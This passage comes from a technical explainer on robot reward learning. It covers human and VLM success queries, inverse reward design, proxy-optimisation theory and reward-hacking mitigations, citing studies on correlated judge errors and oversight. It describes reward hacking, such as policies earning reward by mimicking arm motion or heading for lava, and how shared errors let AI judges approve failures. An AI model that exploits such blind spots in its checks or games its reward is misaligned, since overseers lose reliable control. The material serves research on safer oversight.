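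If the robot asks about the state it is least sure of, a gripper near the handle, the person says that it is not a success. The hidden drawer front still has the highest reward, so the policy keeps training towards it. With an active query, the robot asks about the hidden drawer front instead. If the answer lowers that state's score to 0.10, its reward falls to −2.30 and the open drawer then has the highest reward of the four states.

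Active queries are much worse at finding successes that the classifier underrates. If the open drawer had scored 0.05, the robot would not have asked a person to label it, and the policy would have received little reward for returning to it.

Singh and colleagues also combined the queries with VICE, in a method called VICE-RAQ. A "yes" adds the image to the positives, but a "no" changes nothing because the state is already among the negatives. The answers therefore mainly help with successes that VICE has labelled as failures, even though the argument for choosing highly rated states is about false positives. The images of these successes also remain among the negatives, but the positive label carries far more weight. With 80 positives, 10,000 stored states and training batches split equally between the two, each positive would appear 125 times as often as each stored state.

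### Mugs, cloths and books

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a real robot arm that received only camera images as input. The tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. They supplied 80 photographs of each task completed successfully and tested each trained policy in 10 trials. The original VICE needs millions of steps of practice, so they used a version that could reuse old experience.

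| Task | Practice time | Queries (where used) | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed on every task, so correction during training mattered. The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the robot's steps, but had to be available every two to five minutes.

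The differences between RAQ and VICE are less certain, because ten trials of a trained policy do not show how much the result would change if the robot were trained again. In simulation, Singh and colleagues trained each method five times per task, and RAQ and VICE often succeeded in some runs and failed in others. VICE-RAQ was more consistent, and on a simulated door it reached nearly 100% success in every run. A true reward given only for success rarely led to learning on that task. The classifier can guide learning better than such a reward because it gives partial credit for progress toward the goal.

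For the cloth task, they also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The gripper moved straight to the right place, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box. The classifier worked from images of the cloth, so it could penalise that result.

### A VLM in the person's place

Robotics researchers still train success classifiers, often with more labels and without querying a person during training. *PAKT* (2026) uses about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. A person operates the robot remotely and holds down a button to mark the successes. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. The classifier stays frozen while the policy trains. This works as long as the person has anticipated the near misses that the policy will find.

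Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, replace the person with a VLM, GPT-5.5. Their method, VLMeg, first fine-tunes a video generator on three to five recordings of success. At the start of each attempt, the generator produces a video of how the task should go from there. A small network compares the robot's camera frames with the last part of that video. If no frame reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt gets no success reward and the system doesn't call the VLM. Otherwise, the system shows the VLM the most similar frame, along with the starting frame and the last frame of the generated video.

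This selection is close to an active query, since the system asks about the state with the highest rating. But the answer has a different use. In RAQ, it retrains the classifier and so changes the score of similar states later. In VLMeg, it decides the reward for one attempt:

reward at each step = exploration reward + 10 × VLM's answer

The VLM outputs 1 or 0. The system calculates the exploration reward from similarity to the generated video, and a 0 doesn't change that calculation.

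VLMeg outperformed five VLM-based reward methods, including RoboReward and Robometer, on 12 simulated Metaworld tasks with robots trained from scratch. When Liu and colleagues removed the VLM, the policy could earn high rewards by imitating the arm's movements without moving the object, so the VLM had been correcting an error in the distance measure. In three tasks on a real arm, the VLM also replaced the success signal that a person would otherwise have given by keyboard. People still guided the arm at times during training, but less often as it improved.

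The VLM's accuracy depends heavily on which frame it judges. In a test on 20 images of a tap, GPT-5.5 judged every image correctly when it also saw the starting and finished scenes, compared with 42% without them. In all of these images, the arm was close to its pose in the expert recording. With the arm in other poses, the VLM recognised only two of ten successes and accepted two of ten failures. Unlike most of the other published prompts, those for the tap tasks lack an instruction to ignore the arm's position, so better wording might help. With the current prompts, a robot that turns the tap in a different way may get no credit.

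### When the corrector shares the rater's mistakes

A corrector's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the rater's mistakes it will catch. Suppose a robot fails 1,000 times and the rater wrongly gives 100 of those failures a high score. The corrector also wrongly accepts 100 of the 1,000. If its mistakes are independent of the rater's, it will accept about ten of the 100 overrated failures and catch the other 90. If 60 of its mistakes are on failures the rater also overrated, it will catch only 40. The corrector accepts 10% of all failures in both cases, but active queries send it the ones the rater got wrong.

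In VLMeg, the similarity network and the VLM could make the same mistake because both use the generated video as their standard, and the VLM's prompt describes the last frame as the state after the task is complete. If the generator drew the upper drawer open instead of the middle one, the network would select the frame that best matched the mistake, and the VLM might approve it for the same reason. The VLM might detect the error from the written instruction, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. In GoalLadder, the overlap is complete because one VLM both rates the goal and compares new frames with it.

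Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge on grading tasks and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest between models from the same company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so better judges could be more accurate but less useful as checks on each other.

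These studies tested language models mainly on text, so the overlap may differ for robots. But robot judges appear to share some weaknesses. Liang and colleagues' survey tested 27 of them on real-robot videos and found that broken constraints, such as putting an object in the wrong place, were the hardest case for step-by-step scoring. General-purpose VLMs often detected when a robot dropped something but responded little to a misplaced object, because misplacing an object looks like progress. A VLM that checks another VLM could therefore easily approve a robot putting an object in the wrong drawer.

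Agreement between judges can also hide these errors. *RoboJev* took some of its training labels from robot videos on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently agreed, and dropped any that Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted. This removes mistakes that only one model makes but keeps those that all three share, because a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). *RoboJev* also checked its judge against one person's labels, and the two agreed on 93.3% of 135 clear cases. The person could not give a definite answer for another 65 videos.

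That ability to withhold a verdict is also useful when the camera misses the decisive evidence, which no judge in Liang and colleagues' tests could report. If the gripper hides the front of the drawer, a person can say that they can't tell, or walk over and look. A person knows whether a half-open drawer is good enough, whereas a VLM has to infer it from the instruction and the pictures.

People make mistakes, and few will sit beside a robot for hours. One compromise is to let a VLM answer most queries and have a person check some of the highest-rated states it accepts. If one in ten of those states were a failure, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of containing at least one. Checking 20 states would take fewer questions than Singh and colleagues asked for any of their real tasks.

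The timing of the questions also matters. Liang and colleagues describe Reward-DAgger, a recent system that uses Robometer to decide when to ask a person to intervene. A system that asks for help only when the score is low will miss the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*, which Robometer scored almost as highly as successes.

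## Inverse reward design: treating the stated goal as evidence

Between questions, GoalLadder trains the robot toward only its top-rated image, so if that guess is wrong, the robot still puts all its effort into it. Inverse reward design (IRD) treats a stated goal as evidence about the true objective. The robot infers which objectives could explain what the person specified, and avoids actions that would be bad under any of the plausible ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for hand-written rewards, but the reasoning also applies to goal images. For example, a photograph of an open drawer in a cabinet with nothing on top gives no evidence about whether the person would mind a broken glass.

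### From the written reward to the true one

A designer usually writes a reward with a particular *training environment* in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there. IRD assumes that the better this behaviour is under the true objective, the more likely the designer is to write that reward.

The method describes a route by its *features*, such as the number of squares of grass, dirt and lava that it crosses. The reward for a route is w·φ, which multiplies each feature count in φ by a weight in w and adds up the results. The designer has written the weights w̃. The robot then estimates how probable it is that some other set of weights, w, is the true one:

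P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- M̃ is the training environment.
- φ̃ is the average feature count of the robot's routes in M̃ when it follows the written reward w̃. The product w·φ̃ is therefore how good those routes would be if w were the true reward.
- β measures how skilled the designer is. At zero, the written reward carries no information.
- P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward.
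- Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ) over every reward the designer could have written, where φ is the feature count each one would produce. Without it, weights that give every route a high reward would look probable.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The result is the *posterior*, the robot's updated belief. Computing Z(w) exactly would require planning a route for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it.

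Suppose the robot's route in training crosses eight squares of dirt, one of grass and the target. Then

w·φ̃ = 8 × w_dirt + 1 × w_grass + 1 × w_target + 0 × w_lava

The lava weight drops out because the training environment has no lava. It also drops out of Z(w), since no other reward could have led the robot across lava there. The robot learns something about dirt and grass, but its belief about lava remains the same as its prior. A robot that takes the written reward literally instead uses whatever lava weight w̃ happens to contain.

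### Acting under two possible goals

A posterior does not determine what to do. Suppose a robot can open a drawer with a quick pull, which knocks a glass off the cabinet, or with a slow one, which doesn't. The probability is 0.7 that the person cares only about getting the drawer open fast, and 0.3 that they also care about the glass. With invented rewards:

| Action | Only the drawer matters (0.7) | The glass matters too (0.3) | Average | Worst case |
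|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pull | 10 | −30 | −2 | −30 |
| Slow pull | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that acts on the likelier goal chooses the quick pull. The average and the worst case both favour the slow one.

If breaking the glass is less bad, so that the −30 becomes −5, the average for the quick pull rises to 5.5. A robot that maximises the average now pulls quickly, while one that plans for the worst case still pulls slowly. Worst-case planning ignores probabilities, so the second robot would make the same choice even if the chance that the glass mattered were one in a thousand.

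Planning with the average reward means planning with a single reward, the mean of the posterior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) does this after combining several rewards that a designer wrote separately for different environments. The method is simple, but it gives two actions with the same average reward the same score, even if one risks a disaster.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a paper about training language models, gives a formula that covers both rules and the ground between them:

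cautious reward = −κ × ln(average of exp(−r/κ))

Here r is the reward under each possible goal and κ is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When κ is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average of these rewards, and as κ approaches zero it gives the worst case. In the milder example, the quick pull scores about 5.3 at κ = 100 and 2.8 at κ = 10. The slow pull always scores 4, so the robot switches to it as κ falls. A small κ means strong optimisation, so under this formula a robot becomes more cautious as it optimises harder.

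Sometimes the best worst-case plan is to choose at random, as an example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows. Suppose a robot can open one of two drawers and earns 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Either choice has a worst case of 0, but tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average whichever drawer is right. Choosing at random makes sense when a mistake does little harm, but few people would want a coin toss if one drawer held something fragile.

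Asking about the goal is often better than following any of these rules. In the first version of the glass example, a robot that learned the true goal before acting would earn 10 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, or 8.2 on average. That is 4.2 more than it would earn from the slow pull, so the robot should ask if it will get a correct answer and asking reduces its reward by less than 4.2.

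### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a grid world called Lavaland, where the robot was meant to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, and the written reward did not account for lava. The researchers counted how many runs touched lava.

The robot sampled possible weights from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst case. This worked much better when it took the worst case separately for each square than when it took one for the whole route, probably because the sample was limited. Protecting a whole route requires a single set of weights that assigns a low reward to every unfamiliar terrain at once, whereas in the square-by-square version a different set can do so for each terrain.

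Worst-case planning also depends on where zero reward is set. If standing still earns zero under every set of weights, the robot will move only if moving is better under all of them. Measuring rewards relative to the average feature counts from training worked best, probably because the test map usually had a route similar to those in training.

There were four versions of the task:

- **Side effects.** The robot could recognise lava, but lava was missing from the training map, so nothing in training had tested its weight.
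- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that trusted the wrong sensor would head for the lava.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classified terrain.** A classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target labelled each square first, so it gave lava one of those three labels.

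The IRD robot reliably avoided the trap in the first two versions and did substantially better than a robot that took the reward literally. Results were similar with raw observations. Classified terrain was far harder for every method, because a single lava square labelled as "target" can attract the robot.

The classified version is the closest to using a goal image, because an embedding, like a classifier, compresses the scene before the robot calculates any reward. If the embedding gives a broken glass and an intact one nearly the same numbers, being cautious about those numbers will not keep the robot from breaking the glass.

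The researchers chose the written rewards at random in the first two versions of the experiment and set them by hand in the others. No human designers took part, so the results do not show how well the model of the designer fits real people.

### When the proxy leaves something out

An IRD robot is cautious about features its designer overlooked. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a robot lacks that caution and keeps optimising one incomplete proxy.

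In their model, the state of the world s consists of L attributes, and the person's true utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. The true utility, the proxy and the cost are all continuous, and the robot eventually maximizes the proxy.

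If this process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

The main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is *compact*, which means it is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level u, any such proxy and any attribute it omits, optimisation eventually pushes true utility down to u or below if that attribute's lower bound is low enough. The guarantee fails if the set is not compact for some u.

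An example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows why the lower bound matters. Each state has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. A state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the best one has about 3.32 of each attribute, for a utility of about 6.64.

| Lower bound of beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
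|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

In the last two rows, the robot gives up enormous amounts of beauty for almost no extra happiness. In the first row, any damage is limited and depends on the starting point. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when the robot starts with three of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 when it starts with two of each.

Neth objects that the theorem shows only that optimisation would be ruinous if things could get bad enough, and that its compactness condition rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth's simpler condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, if the process settles on a final state, that state is worse than the starting one. This conclusion is weaker than "arbitrarily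 low", but its condition is much easier to believe.

It also suits a household robot better, since a glass can break only once. But the model is a poor fit for the single task of opening a drawer. It assumes that sacrificing an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy, and breaking a glass does not usually help the robot open a drawer. The theorem is more relevant to broad tasks in which everything competes for the same time, money or attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system that trades community well-being for advertising revenue.

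A stated goal can include every attribute and still be misspecified. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes a restaurant agent that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent values meals too highly relative to satisfaction, its best plan can sacrifice satisfaction completely.

They also show that a high rate of agreement guarantees little. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last one causes a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the last at 1, so it chooses the crash. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that such a proxy exists however small the permitted disagreement is. They stress that the proof doesn't establish how often training would produce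 one.

### How often a person must revise the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed the case where a person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. With no further assumptions, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when that helps the proxy.

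The person then needs to know the *sensitivity* of each attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much true utility increases when the robot spends one more unit of resources on that attribute. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, increasing the proxy also increases true utility, but only near the current state. The guarantee holds if the robot moves less between revisions than the distance over which the proxy remains valid. It also requires that each extra unit of an attribute never adds more utility or requires fewer resources than the one before.

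In Neth's example, suppose the world starts with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, which uses all the resources and gives a utility of 6. A unit of resources adds about 0.36 to utility when used for happiness and 0.09 when used for beauty, so the person makes happiness the proxy. The robot then raises happiness by 0.1 units a day.

If the person checks every five days, they find on day 15 that happiness is 3.5 and beauty is 3.12. Beauty now has the higher sensitivity, so they switch the proxy to beauty while utility is 6.62. If they check every 20 days, happiness is 4 and beauty is 2 by the first check, and utility has risen to 6.64 and fallen back to its starting value of 6. Accuracy matters as much as frequency, because utility falls from the first day if the person wrongly makes beauty the proxy at the start.

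To guarantee that the process reaches the best possible state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant. The proxy then consists of the most and least sensitive attributes at each revision.

Neth replies that a person who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. A more modest strategy, which cannot guarantee a gain, is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when things get worse. It requires only judging whether life is improving, though that can also be hard when harm is delayed or has other causes.

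Revising the proxy goal also fails if the reviser cannot observe what the proxy omits. For example, changing GoalLadder's target more often would not protect a vase outside the camera's view.

### A wrong model of the designer

IRD has a similar weakness, because its posterior is only as good as its assumptions about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot has to know: the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and the behaviour each would produce.

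Setting the skill parameter β too high can make the robot overconfident about the objective. Suppose the behaviour in training scores 0.5 higher under one possible objective than under another, and the two are otherwise equal. The robot then treats the first as about 1.6 times as probable with β = 1, and 148 times as probable with β = 10. If the designer was careless, the robot with β = 10 has nearly ruled out an objective that may well be the true one.

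*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Such cases may be unusual. The paper also shows that, under additional assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and better models of people consistently led to better inferred rewards in its experiments.

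The true objective must also be among the possibilities the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. A weighted sum of red, green and blue probably can't express "avoid lava but not brown dirt", so the posterior would be spread over objectives that are all wrong. Worst-case planning would then guard only against outcomes that score badly under those objectives, which may not be the outcomes that are actually dangerous.

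*Grounded in Imagination* (2026) loosens this restriction for household robots. Its agent writes open-ended questions about what it doesn't know, including what the instruction means, instead of starting with a fixed list of possible goals. It assigns probabilities to the possible answers and decides which to keep based on what happens as it acts. This allows far more possibilities than a list of weights, but the agent still has to think of the right question.

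### Too cautious to be useful

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would steer around a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how a robot can learn from fewer demonstrations. A robot that will already avoid a place doesn't need to learn exactly how bad it is, so the method requests demonstrations only where they could change the robot's behaviour. VICE-RAQ uses a similar logic when it asks people to label highly rated states.

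Another reply is to plan for something less extreme than the worst case, using *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which averages over, say, the worst 10% of the posterior. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested CVaR against planning for the average in 100 small grid worlds. The robot saw five short demonstrations in each and inferred a posterior over rewards. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best possible policy. ValueWalk is a slow reference method that samples from the true posterior, QVIRL is the new method, and AVRIL is an older fast one.

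| Method | Planning | Score under the true reward | Score in the worst 10% of plausible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

Caution made little difference with the two accurate posteriors, and most of the changes were within the margin of error. It helped most with AVRIL, the least trustworthy posterior, where it turned a policy worse than random into a mediocre one. AVRIL was badly overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. In this test, using a better posterior helped more than adding caution.

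Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do without a posterior. They consider every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under a reference policy, and train the robot for the worst of them. If the true reward is in that set, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

ρ × G − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − G²)

G is the new policy's gain in proxy reward, and D measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. With G = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 0.5, the formula gives −0.37, so the true result could get worse. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalises moving away from the reference policy.

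The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy already visits. In other situations, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be. For a robot arm that has never opened a drawer, an open drawer could therefore be as bad as lava.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a milder approach, reducing the reward wherever the robot is unsure of it. This cut reward hacking by 93.6% in grid worlds. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that language models trained more conservatively on stored data hacked their reward more when training continued on their own new answers.

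### Several possible images

The parts of a cautious system for camera images exist, but mostly in separate projects. Bajgar and colleagues inferred a posterior over rewards directly from the screen in two Atari games, which earlier methods of this kind had not managed. The resulting policies scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that keeps only one best guess. However, they compared average and cautious planning in the grid worlds, not in these games. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses camera images to predict a robot's reward and a measure of confidence in that prediction, which can reveal when something is blocking the view. A cautious planner could use that measure to discount a high score for a hidden drawer front.

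GoalLadder already stores ten candidate images, so it could train on several at once. If every image showed an open drawer but a different arm position, averaging the rewards would probably make the arm's position matter less and reduce the distance error. Using the worst-case reward would work badly, because no single pose matches all ten images.

The Elo ratings could not be used directly as the probabilities, because they also reflect the VLM's systematic errors. An IRD-style posterior would need to replace the model of the designer with a model of the VLM's mistakes, for example one that accounts for a gripper blocking the view of a shut drawer.
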